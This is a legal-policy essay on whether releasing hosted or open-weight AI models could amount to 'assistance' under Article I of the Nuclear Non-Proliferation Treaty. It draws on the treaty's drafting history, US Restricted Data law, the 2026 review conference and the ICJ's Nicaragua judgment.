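# Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the release of capable AI models

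## What Article I says and how an AI model could come under it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments signed it in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968, it came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Under the treaty, only five countries count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members agree never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

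In Article I, the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other countries get them. Companies in the United States and China now offer AI models that answer expert questions in science and engineering for users almost anywhere, and anyone can download and keep some of those models. This raises the legal questions of whether releasing such a model can breach Article I, and whether the secrecy laws of the other nuclear-armed states would stop a developer there from releasing one.

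Governments have not answered either question. The treaty's members hold a review conference roughly every five years. The latest ended in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, after the 2015 and 2022 conferences had each stalled on a regional issue (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). It did not address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Diplomats who do raise AI are often concerned with its use in the command systems of existing weapons, whereas Article I concerns the making of new ones. On 4 December 2026, for example, a group of 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control (Lederer 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

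### Three promises, of which one reaches knowledge

In Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), each of the five nuclear-weapon states promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, such as through a middleman. In the assistance clause, each also promises "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a country outside the five to build or acquire such weapons. Both promises also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government cannot avoid them by calling a bomb a peaceful explosive.

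The ban on transfer, direct or indirect, applies to objects. The long dispute over nuclear sharing illustrates this. The United States keeps some of its weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and Russia now keeps some in Belarus. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, by the international lawyer Anna Hood (2025), sets out the competing readings. If "transfer" means moving a weapon from one place to another, stationing one abroad seems forbidden. If it means giving up possession or control, stationing seems allowed as long as American or Russian officers hold on to the weapon. Both readings require a weapon. Downloading a description of a bomb gives nobody a bomb or control over an existing one, so an AI model that conveys only knowledge falls outside the transfer promises however one reads them.

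Hood examined the drafting records and five decades of state practice and found that the treaty does not settle whether a nuclear-weapon state may station its weapons abroad in peacetime. If the text leaves that question open for physical bombs, it is unlikely to give a clear answer about software.

The assistance clause does not specify any particular kind of help. Its words "in any way" are very broad, and on their face they could cover money, parts, training or information. Drafting history and later practice show how governments have actually understood "assist". Article IV, however, is an argument against the widest reading. It commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and much nuclear science serves both reactors and weapons. If the assistance clause covered every fact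 that a bomb-maker might find useful, it would defeat Article IV. But Article IV protects only peaceful uses and makes its rights subject to Articles I and II, so it does not protect information with no use outside a weapons programme. Information with both peaceful and weapons uses is harder to classify, and so is a general-purpose AI model, which will help with reactor engineering and much else.

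In Article II, the counterpart to Article I, members without nuclear weapons promise not to "seek or receive any assistance" in manufacturing them. The article does not require the help to come from a government, so a state whose weapons scientists got help from a foreign chatbot could be in breach even if the chatbot's home country had done nothing wrong.

### Who makes the promise, and who must not receive help

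Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of what weapons it has today. Lederer counts nine countries that have nuclear weapons or are believed to have them. Four of them (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) do not meet this definition, so they are non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty.

Article I's assistance clause bans helping any non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons, whereas Article II binds only each such state that is "Party to the Treaty". This difference matters because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The assistance clause has no exception for states that already have the bomb, so the United States would breach Article I if it helped Pakistan build a warhead, even though Pakistan has already built many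 and has no obligations under the treaty.

Article I does not bind any of those four countries, nor does it bind Canada, Japan or any other member without nuclear weapons. Article II bars such members from receiving help with a bomb but not from giving it. An AI model from a Canadian company therefore could not breach Article I, whatever it was able to do. The clause also covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so it does not cover help that one of the five gives another.

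Only states are parties to the NPT, so a release by a company such as OpenAI or Alibaba could put a state in breach of Article I only if the law treated the release as that state's own act, or if the state itself had done something that amounted to help.

Article I bars a government from giving a terrorist group a finished nuclear bomb but not from teaching the group how to build one. The ban on transfer covers any recipient, while the assistance clause covers only help to states. Teaching the group would be a breach, however, if it were a front for a government's weapons programme. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bars its members from assisting "anyone", and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* reads that word as covering companies, non-state actors and individuals. But none of the nine nuclear-armed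 countries has joined, and all nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference.

Lawyers usually treat nuclear terrorism separately from non-proliferation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, Nilsson (2025), a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security office, distinguishes non-proliferation, which aims at states that want weapons, from nuclear security, which protects material and facilities from criminals and terrorists. Nuclear security has its own legal instruments, including a convention on nuclear terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which binds all states. Both governments and criminals can use a model released worldwide, but only use by or for a state can bring the release under Article I.

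### Models, weights and the two ways of releasing them

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what should come next. Its developer starts with a huge set of random numbers, called weights, and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on enormous quantities of text, such as websites, books and scientific papers. The weights store what the model has learned, so it no longer needs the original text after training. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper, describes the weights as "just numbers". A user needs separate software to run them.

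Developers let people use a model in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests through a website or, from another program, through an interface known as an API. Because every request goes through those computers, the developer can screen it, refuse it, record it, close the user's account, or shut down the model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the file of numbers itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, offline if they like, without anyone else seeing what they ask. CFG's *Beyond the binary* explains that the weights capture what the model has learned, so others can also reuse, modify or adapt it. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a report from a US Commerce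 Department agency, points out that people can share these altered copies without the developer ever knowing. The developer also cannot recall copies that are already in circulation. Even so, the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

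The two kinds of release look quite different to a lawyer asking who helped whom. With a hosted service, the company helps account holders one answer at a time and knows at least something about them. With an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights once, and strangers do everything else on their own machines.

A model trained only on public material might still provide sensitive information. NTIA notes that language models can reproduce existing "dual-use" information, meaning facts that could support the making of a weapon but are not sensitive in themselves. A model may also combine public facts into something sensitive. Public knowledge of a technical subject is scattered over textbooks, journals and old government reports, and a person might need years to find the pieces and see how they fit. A model has learned from a large share of that material, and it may connect the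 pieces on request or work out a missing step by calculation. A model with a search tool can also fetch documents that were never in its training text.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public sources, and the US government classified the result. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, also at Princeton, recall his case in *AI "Born Secret"?*, their essay on AI and nuclear secrecy. They argue that models become more likely to run into the same secrecy law as they approach the abilities of a physics student like Phillips.

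Anyone seeking secret information in a model's weights has to question the model, because the file contains no passages to read. The answers may be wrong, and even the developer can be unsure what a model is able to produce until someone tests it.

### Restricted Data, the American baseline

American law is a useful baseline because it makes nuclear information secret by subject, whoever produced it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this information Restricted Data. It covers any data on how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, how to produce special nuclear material, and how to generate energy from that material, except for data the government has declassified. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most official secrets, it is secret from the start, without an official having to classify it. The criminal provision, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*,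 applies to anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully". Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can bring life in prison. Disclosing it with "reason to believe" that someone will use it that way can bring ten years.

The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are less absolute than the nickname suggests. New information within the definition is only presumed secret until a Department of Energy official has ruled on it. If a private person produced it without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice. Basic physics, mathematics and engineering are presumed unclassified. But publication does not automatically lift the secrecy, and the rules include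 a warning to officials that open literature may contain data that is still classified. An AI developer in the United States therefore cannot assume it is safe because all its training text was public. Its position before the Secretary has signed anything is much less clear.

Zhang and Henderson apply this law to AI models and reach different conclusions for open and hosted release. If the public can extract nuclear information from an open model's weights, then the weights, or perhaps only the ones that hold it, might be secret from the moment training put it there. If the developer can prevent the model from disclosing the information, as a hosted service can with filters, then perhaps only the outputs are secret. On intent, they add that AI companies have warned in public that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, and that a prosecutor could use those warnings to show that a company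 had "reason to believe" its model would do harm.

The split is a sensible guide to where the danger lies but a weaker reading of the law. A filter does not change what the weights contain, yet on Zhang and Henderson's view the same file's legal status would change if the developer moved it from a screened service to public download. The federal rules define classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals" classified information, and a hosted model's weights could meet that description too, at least for the employees who can run it without the filter. The better case for treating hosted models differently is that the developer has not disclosed the weights to anyone outside, since the crime is communicating the data. That defence holds only while the filter works, and Zhang and Henderson themselves describe such safeguards as "fairly porous".

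## How governments have read "assist, encourage, or induce" since 1965

Unlike American secrecy law, Article I has no agency to apply it and no courts to settle disputes. The NPT also does not define "assist", "encourage" or "induce", so anyone who wants to know what the five nuclear-weapon states promised has to use the general rules for reading treaties and look at what governments have said and done about the clause since they began drafting it in 1965.

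### The rules for reading a treaty

The rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Governments adopted the convention in 1969, a year after the NPT, and it took effect in 1980. Hood still applies the two articles to the NPT because lawyers widely accept that they recorded customary law that already bound states in 1970, when the NPT took effect.

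Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must read a treaty's words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in light of the rest of the treaty and its purpose. The interpreter must also take account of any later agreement among the parties about what the treaty means, and of any later practice that shows such an agreement. If the meaning is still ambiguous or obscure, Article 32 allows the interpreter to consult the drafting records.

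Negotiating documents and later practice both have to pass strict tests to count as evidence. A negotiating document counts only if it reveals an understanding that the negotiators shared, so a paper from one or two governments is not enough unless the others saw it and agreed. Later practice has to be "concordant, common and consistent". A review conference decision can count, whatever its form, if it expresses real agreement on what the treaty means. Silence can sometimes count as agreement.

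Under these rules, the assistance clause covers help with making or otherwise acquiring a nuclear weapon, or with getting control of one. Help with a hospital's reactor is not a breach merely because the same state also has a weapons programme. The words "in any way" widen the forms that help can take, but the clause does not specify how much the help must contribute, or what the helper must know or intend.

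The rest of the treaty narrows the clause somewhat. Article III(2) lets members export equipment for producing plutonium or enriched uranium to states without nuclear weapons, for peaceful purposes, as long as international inspectors can check what happens to the material. This is allowed even though the equipment could help a bomb-maker. But the treaty's aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons favours a wider reading. Because the treaty supports both readings, an interpreter may turn to the drafting records.

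### The drafts of 1965 to 1968

The Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva was the main forum for the negotiations, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the core of the treaty, and they disagreed about NATO. In December 1960 the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, had proposed giving the alliance five submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles, and by 1964 the plan involved crews from several countries. Soviet leaders feared that this "multilateral force" would put West German servicemen within reach of nuclear weapons. The dispute over transfer and control stalled the negotiations for almost three years, according to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025). The assistance clause was much less disputed, which is one reason the record on it is thin.

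Shaker (2016), whose treatise on the negotiations first came out in 1980, traced the clause through the drafts. The first American draft, of 17 August 1965, barred countries with and without nuclear weapons from helping to manufacture them. The Soviet draft of 24 September would have obliged all parties to refrain from "any support, encouragement or inducement" to states seeking nuclear weapons. In March 1966 the Americans added encouragement and inducement to their own text and extended the ban on help to cover testing a weapon and preparing to manufacture one. Both added words come from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

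The two governments presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967. By then they had dropped the references to preparations and testing, as well as the promise by countries without nuclear weapons not to help others.

Shaker concluded from the missing reference to preparations that a state without nuclear weapons may accept help from a nuclear-weapon state with activities that do not constitute or involve manufacture. That would matter a great deal for information, since people design a bomb before they build it. But the conclusion depends on where manufacture begins, which the negotiators knew they had not settled. Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked on which rung the treaty should place the block. She thought banning only the final act would come too late, and that probing scientists' laboratory research would be difficult and unwelcome.

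William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the fullest American answer during the Senate's 1968 hearings on the treaty. He declined to define manufacture but listed signs of it. Evidence that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building an experimental prototype or producing components "which would only have relevance to a nuclear explosive device" would count as manufacture. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme and research on plutonium-fuelled reactors would not, as long as both were open to inspection. Switzerland had sent the committee's chairmen a similar reading in November 1967, which treated enrichment and the extraction of plutonium for civil purposes as lawful.

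Foster's test covers activities some way down Myrdal's ladder, and it separates things with a civil use from things that only a bomb-maker needs. It addresses what the recipient is doing but not what a helper must know. Its legal weight is also limited, because Foster was an American official answering American senators. Hood points out that one country's domestic records help to interpret a treaty with many parties only if they show an understanding that all the negotiators shared.

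### Two Egyptian amendments

On 26 September 1967 Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, proposed two changes. One would have committed each nuclear-weapon state to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that no person or company under its jurisdiction that was "engaged in nuclear activities" took part in anything that Article I forbids. The Egyptian delegate argued that firms independent of the state already played a large part in the arms trade, and that the treaty should not depend on differences between national legal systems. Nigeria proposed a similar duty for every member.

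The Soviet Union and the United States refused. The Soviet delegate replied that the two articles already covered every possible recipient, including private individuals, but this did not answer the question about private suppliers. The American delegate said that because US law kept the government in control of work on nuclear weapons, the treaty needed to cover only what governments undertake.

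Egypt dropped the matter. Georges Fischer, a French scholar of the treaty, thought the negotiators should have accepted both proposals because the private sector's role in the nuclear field was growing. Shaker thought the omission did little harm, since the state with jurisdiction over a private violator would be responsible for the violation. His view is too sweeping, as the World Court's 1986 judgment on the Nicaraguan contras shows. The American reply was reasonable in the 1960s, when government laboratories and their contractors did the weapons work. It is much weaker for a company, such as an AI developer, that could produce weapons knowledge without doing weapons work.

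Egypt's other amendment would have added to Article II a promise by states without nuclear weapons not to assist, encourage or induce one another. The two superpowers had included such a ban in their own 1965 drafts but now rejected it. Without the ban, a member with no nuclear weapons could help a country outside the treaty build a bomb and claim it had kept to the letter of the treaty. The British writer Elizabeth Young thought the Egyptians had Israel or South Africa in mind.

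The Soviet and American delegates answered that they would regard such help as a violation anyway. The American explained that it would immediately raise the presumption that the helper was trying to develop nuclear weapons for itself. They also pointed to the export controls in Article III(2). Young found the presumption naive. She suggested that a government that had decided to build a bomb might hire help and leave the treaty at the last moment. Mason Willrich, an American lawyer, saw no legal obstacle to a member supplying uranium for a non-member's weapons, because Article III(2) covers only exports for peaceful purposes.

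Young and Willrich had the stronger argument, because the same American delegation had conceded that the treaty permitted whatever it did not specifically prohibit. Shaker called the gap dangerous and urged the parties to close it by amendment. They never have, and an amendment would need the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

The gap also lets members without nuclear weapons help the five with theirs, for instance by selling them uranium, though Shaker records that Canada would sell only for peaceful uses. The United States wanted the five to stay free to help one another so that it could keep assisting the British warhead programme.

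### The exchange of scientific information

While Egypt tried and failed to tighten Articles I and II, other countries widened Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy. The August 1967 draft gave members only a right to take part in the exchange of information. A Mexican proposal led to the more precise phrase "scientific and technological information". Nigeria argued that a right to take part in an exchange means little if nobody has to supply the information, and the final text includes an undertaking to "facilitate" the exchange. Italy, which was short of fuel, secured the addition of equipment and materials.

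An American delegate described the result as a commitment to action by the nuclear powers and others able to contribute. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was more guarded. He told the Senate he expected countries to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and perhaps only if they got something in return.

The preamble goes further, affirming that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members, including "technological by-products" of the development of nuclear explosives. Shaker notes that uranium isotope separation, plutonium extraction and high-speed computers all owed something to weapons research. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, dismissed the industrial value of such by-products as "infinitesimal". Still, the members accepted in principle that some of what weapons laboratories had learned would be available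 to all of them.

That makes it hard to read "assist" as covering all knowledge with a military origin. A scientific fact discovered in a weapons laboratory can be proper to share if its use is peaceful.

### Any help, knowing help or deliberate help

Governments have rarely, if ever, directly debated how much help breaches Article I or what state of mind the helper must have. Their positions on related questions support three readings.

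On the broadest reading, any help that brings a state closer to a bomb breaches Article I, regardless of what the helper knew. Non-aligned countries came closest to this reading in the 1960s. Burma wanted a "watertight" treaty, India wanted one that forbade proliferation in every form, and the UN General Assembly had asked in 1965 for a text without loopholes. At the 2005 review conference, Libya said that nuclear-weapon states should share technology and know-how only for peaceful purposes.

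The best arguments for this reading are the words "in any way" and the treaty's aim, since a bomb built with accidental help is as dangerous as any other. But almost any nuclear assistance is potentially useful to a weapons programme, as Shaker observed. Taken literally, this reading would forbid training foreign physicists. "In any way" also more naturally describes the form of help than its amount.

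The reading at the other extreme is that a state breaches Article I only if it helps in order to get another state a bomb. No government seems to have stated this as its reading of the assistance clause, but American officials leaned towards purpose as the test, in Foster's list and in the presumption that a country helping an outsider must want a weapon for itself. The wording gives this reading some support, because "assist" appears beside "encourage" and "induce", which describe deliberate conduct. The reading also protects ordinary nuclear trade. But it would excuse a government that sold bomb components purely for the money. The drafters also used the phrase "peaceful purposes" in Articles III and IV but put nothing like it in the promise in Article I, which counts against a purpose test there.

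Under a middle reading, a state would breach the clause by giving substantial help while knowing it would go to a weapons programme. The clearest statement of this standard concerns the 2017 ban treaty, whose clause is almost the same. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with that treaty, requires a causal link, a significant contribution and knowledge that the conduct would assist a banned activity "in the ordinary course of events". The help need not be essential, but the banned activity must be under way or close at hand, not "only a theoretical possibility". The Monitor expressly includes expert information among the unlawful kinds of help.

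The general law on when states are responsible for wrongful acts contains a similar standard. A briefing note by the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that law as a guide to the scope and limits of "assistance". Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on the subject, a state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. But Article 16 also requires that the act would be wrongful if the aiding state had committed it, and the NPT does not forbid the five nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear weapons. Pakistan does not breach the NPT by making them either, because it never joined. Article 16 can therefore help interpret "assist", but the breach itself has to be established under Article I.

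The knowledge standard is the most convincing of the three. It allows the peaceful nuclear cooperation that Article IV protects, and it covers a seller who is indifferent to a buyer's known plans for a bomb. But it comes from other legal instruments, and the NPT's members have never agreed to it. It also leaves open how specific the knowledge must be. A government may know that a particular laboratory will use its help for a bomb, or only that someone might. That difference could decide whether releasing something to the whole world violates Article I.

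"Encourage" and "induce" have had even less attention. For the ban treaty, the Monitor takes "encourage" to mean persuading or trying to persuade someone to do something the treaty bans, whether or not they do it, and "induce" to mean offering something in return.

### The same words in later treaties

Governments have reused the clause several times. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a version of it, and so does the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose members promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. The 2017 ban treaty repeats that wording almost unchanged, despite complaints during drafting that it was vague. The Netherlands asked the drafting conference to define the three verbs and Singapore called the provision "not clear", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*.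 One worry was that the clause might cover unrelated trade. The final text has no definitions.

An interpreter may use the Chemical Weapons Convention as supporting evidence, because all five nuclear-weapon states belong to it and Article 31 also allows for other rules of international law that bind the parties. The convention's members run large chemical industries and trade in substances with both civil and military uses, which they could hardly do if "in any way" made every useful contribution a breach. The ban treaty is weaker evidence of what the five states promised in the NPT, since none of them has joined it.

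Unlike Article I, the chemical and ban treaties restrain every member and cover help to anyone. Both also require members to make it a crime for people and companies under their jurisdiction to do what the treaty bans, which is a stronger version of the duty Egypt proposed in 1967.

During the NPT negotiations, the superpowers considered an explicit duty to control private companies and rejected it. This makes it hard to argue that the later treaties only spelled out what the NPT already implied.

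The ban treaty's rule on seeking or receiving help is broader too. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on seeking or receiving assistance* contrasts it with Article II of the NPT, which forbids seeking or receiving help only with manufacture. The ban treaty also bars its members from asking for help with possessing, testing or using nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear sharing and the missing judge

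Governments have disagreed for decades about how Article I applies to American weapons in Europe. The dispute concerns "transfer" and "control" rather than "assist", but the methods of argument are the same. Hood applies the Vienna Convention's steps for interpreting treaties and finds that most of them don't produce an answer.

The negotiating history does not settle what Article I means because the two superpowers avoided agreeing on it. In the secret talks of 1966 and 1967 the Americans gave up the multilateral force and worked on wording loose enough to accommodate their existing arrangements with allies. On 28 April 1967 they sent Moscow a paper setting out their view that stationing weapons on an ally's territory involved no transfer, and that the treaty would no longer control matters once the allies decided to go to war.

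The Soviet Union neither endorsed this nor publicly opposed it. Nicholas Katzenbach, the US under secretary of state, wrote in 1968 that the Americans had warned the Soviets that taking an official position against it would create "a very serious problem", but that the Soviets could not be expected to be bound by an interpretation that was not theirs. Selezneva, a Russian analyst, describes a compromise in which Moscow "allegedly agreed" to accept limited sharing.

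Even a firm deal between the United States and the Soviet Union would not have been enough, since the other negotiators had to share the understanding. The Americans told their NATO allies and some key delegations of their view, but a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. Washington published its view on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature. By then, 56 countries had signed.

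Later practice is just as inconclusive. The 1975 review conference declared, while both superpowers kept nuclear weapons abroad, that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II. But Yugoslavia put on record that the declaration did not faithfully reflect members' positions. The 1985 conference only "acknowledged" the nuclear-weapon states' own declarations that they had complied.

The method did work in one respect. The 1985 conference agreed that members must observe the articles strictly to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". Hood concludes from this, and from the lack of any provision suspending the treaty in wartime, that the NPT applies in war and that the United States may not hand over control of its nuclear weapons to allies even then.

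Governments' legal positions have closely followed their own nuclear deployments. The Soviet Union muted its criticism of NATO while its own weapons were in Eastern Europe. At the 1975 conference it also opposed discussing a proposal to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from other countries, as Shaker reports. After Russia had brought its weapons home, it accused the United States and its allies of violating the treaty on 27 April 2015, as Alberque (2017) recounts. In 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station weapons in Belarus, said the Americans had done the same for decades, and maintained that this broke no obligation. A government deciding whether a software release counts as assistance would presumably first consider which country's companies were releasing it.

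No court has ruled on which side is right, and none is likely to. The NPT has no provision for sending disputes to a court. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material, but it has no mandate to police Article I. The International Court of Justice can decide a case between two states only if both consent. Britain is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that accepts the court's jurisdiction in general, and since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four also consent and take part. The Security Council could act, but each of the five has a veto there. The General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion, which would carry weight but not be binding.

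Hood advises opponents of nuclear sharing to rely on Article VI, the duty to pursue disarmament, rather than on Articles I and II. Article VI is of little use to anyone worried about assistance.

### Artificial intelligence at the 2026 conferences

Members were already discussing AI before the 2026 review conference, mostly as a danger in the systems that control existing weapons. *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026) reports that at the 2025 preparatory meeting, Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation" and Brazil said that AI in command systems made nuclear use more likely. A few delegations wanted to discuss technology that could help inspectors, but how emerging technologies might support non-proliferation had received little attention.

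The conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and focused on the same concern. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft that referred to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Several states wanted stronger wording, and the next version named the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in command systems. By the last draft, only a vaguer reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies remained, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

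The drafts also contained a mild paragraph that noted the discussion of nuclear sharing and recommended "sustained dialogue" on Articles I and II. Several NATO members objected, and the last draft left it out.

The conference collapsed mainly over a line declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, not over any of these deletions. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran would not accept it, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May Viet announced that he would not put the document forward, because he saw no consensus.

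The reports by the United Nations, the Arms Control Association and Rauf mention no delegation that raised the release of AI models. However, they concentrate on the drafts and the main statements, and could easily have left out a point made in a working paper. The AI language they describe in the drafts concerned command systems and emerging technologies in general, so adopting it would not have clarified what "assist" means.

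Because the draft was not adopted, it is not an agreement under Article 31. The last review conference to adopt a final document was in 2010, long before chatbots could answer expert physics questions, so members have not agreed on anything at these conferences that bears on such systems. The next conference is due in 2031, with a first preparatory meeting in 2028.

Lederer reported that the ban treaty's first review conference, in the week ending 4 December 2026, also warned about AI in command systems. That treaty would be a more natural place to raise model release, because its members must restrain private companies. But an interpretation adopted there would not have bound non-members such as the United States and China, where the companies releasing the most capable models are based.

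## When a publication makes a state responsible: the Nicaraguan contra manual

No court has interpreted Article I, but in 1986 the World Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by publishing a manual for rebels in Nicaragua that encouraged them to commit abuses. The court refused to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts.

### A manual for the contras

After the left-wing Sandinistas took power in Nicaragua in 1979, rebel groups known as the contras fought them with money, weapons and training from the CIA. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. The Court rejected that argument in November and later decided the rest of the case without the United States, which had stopped taking part.

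Nicaragua put two publications in evidence before the International Court of Justice (1986). The first, the *Freedom Fighter's Manual*, was an illustrated guide to simple sabotage. Only newspaper reports linked it to the CIA, so the court refused to treat it as an American act. The evidence was better for the second, a Spanish-language manual on psychological operations in guerrilla warfare, because a committee of the US Congress had reported that the CIA prepared it.

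Most of the Spanish manual's military advice was lawful. But it also advised readers to "neutralize" judges, police and security officials in front of an assembled crowd, which would first "formulate accusations" against them. Other passages covered shooting citizens who tried to leave a town, hiring professional criminals for particular "jobs", and leading demonstrators into clashes so that some would die as martyrs.

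The CIA supplied the manual to the FDN, a contra group. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, testified that about 2,000 copies went to members after he had some of the worst pages torn out and replaced. Press reports described a second edition of 3,000 copies, about 100 of which reached Nicaragua attached to balloons. One report quoted Chamorro as saying the manual had helped train dozens of guerrilla leaders over six months, and another quoted him as saying "people did not read it".

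The judges held that the United States had a duty to respect the basic principles of the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, and therefore a duty not to encourage anyone fighting in Nicaragua to violate them. Advising rebels to kill officials after a sham trial was contrary to the ban on executions without a proper court. The judges then asked whether the CIA had given this encouragement in circumstances where such abuses were "likely or foreseeable".

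The Court held by fourteen votes to one that the United States had, through the manual, encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law. CIA officials had explained that they wrote the manual to moderate the rebels' behaviour, but this counted against the United States because it showed that the officials already knew of allegations of abuses. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented from most of the other findings but voted for this one.

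The congressional committee blamed "negligence, not intent to violate the law", and found that hardly anyone at the CIA except the author had paid attention to the manual. According to press reports, the author was a low-level contract employee, and the agency tried to recall copies once Congress found out. None of this changed the judges' decision. The judges also did not require proof that any rebel had killed someone because of the manual. It was enough that the encouragement was "likely to be effective".

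The decisive facts were that a state agency wrote the manual, that it supplied the text to a particular armed group, and that its officials had reason to expect abuses from that group. Only the first would be true of a government document on open sale. The judges did not have to decide how foreseeable harm must be for a state to be responsible when anyone in the world can obtain the text.

The ruling also depended on a specific rule against encouragement. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, explains that a state is not usually responsible for inciting another state's wrongful act. A treaty can make an exception, and Article I does. Its assistance clause forbids encouraging a non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons, even if that state is doing nothing unlawful.

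The comparison is weaker for technical information, because the CIA's manual recommended committing abuses. An accurate account of how a bomb works may recommend nothing, and a government that published such an account could breach Article I only by "assisting". The foreseeability test concerned encouragement, so applying it to assistance is an analogy. It is a reasonable one, since encouragement and assistance both raise the question of what the publisher could expect its readers to do.

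### Why the rebels' abuses were not American acts

Nicaragua also wanted the Court to treat the contras' murders and kidnappings as acts of the United States. The judges accepted that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, but held that even a "preponderant or decisive" part in this support, in choosing targets and in planning operations was not enough in itself to make the contras' acts its own. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

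The power to stop the contras' aid did not amount to control either. The judges found too little evidence that the Americans had actually used that power to direct the rebels. They also noted that the contras had reportedly kept fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October 1984.

In Duško Tadić's 1999 appeal, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, under which a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group could be enough. Financing and equipping the group still did not suffice; the state also had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations. In 2007 the World Court kept its own stricter test for state responsibility. Neither test would make a government responsible for the acts of a private publisher that it merely subsidised.

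The United States still lost most of the case because of its own acts. By twelve votes to three, the Court held that arming, training and financing the contras breached the duty not to intervene in another country's affairs. Article I similarly prohibits the help itself, so an accuser need not show that the helping state controlled the weapons programme. But the accuser must show that the help came from the state, which is difficult when a private company published the information.

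### When a private act counts as the state's own

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contain the rules for deciding this. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. They start from the principle that a state is not responsible for everything its citizens and companies do.

Article 4 attributes the conduct of any state organ to the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, including ministries, courts, provincial authorities and intelligence agencies. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. The CIA's poor supervision of its manual would therefore be no defence.

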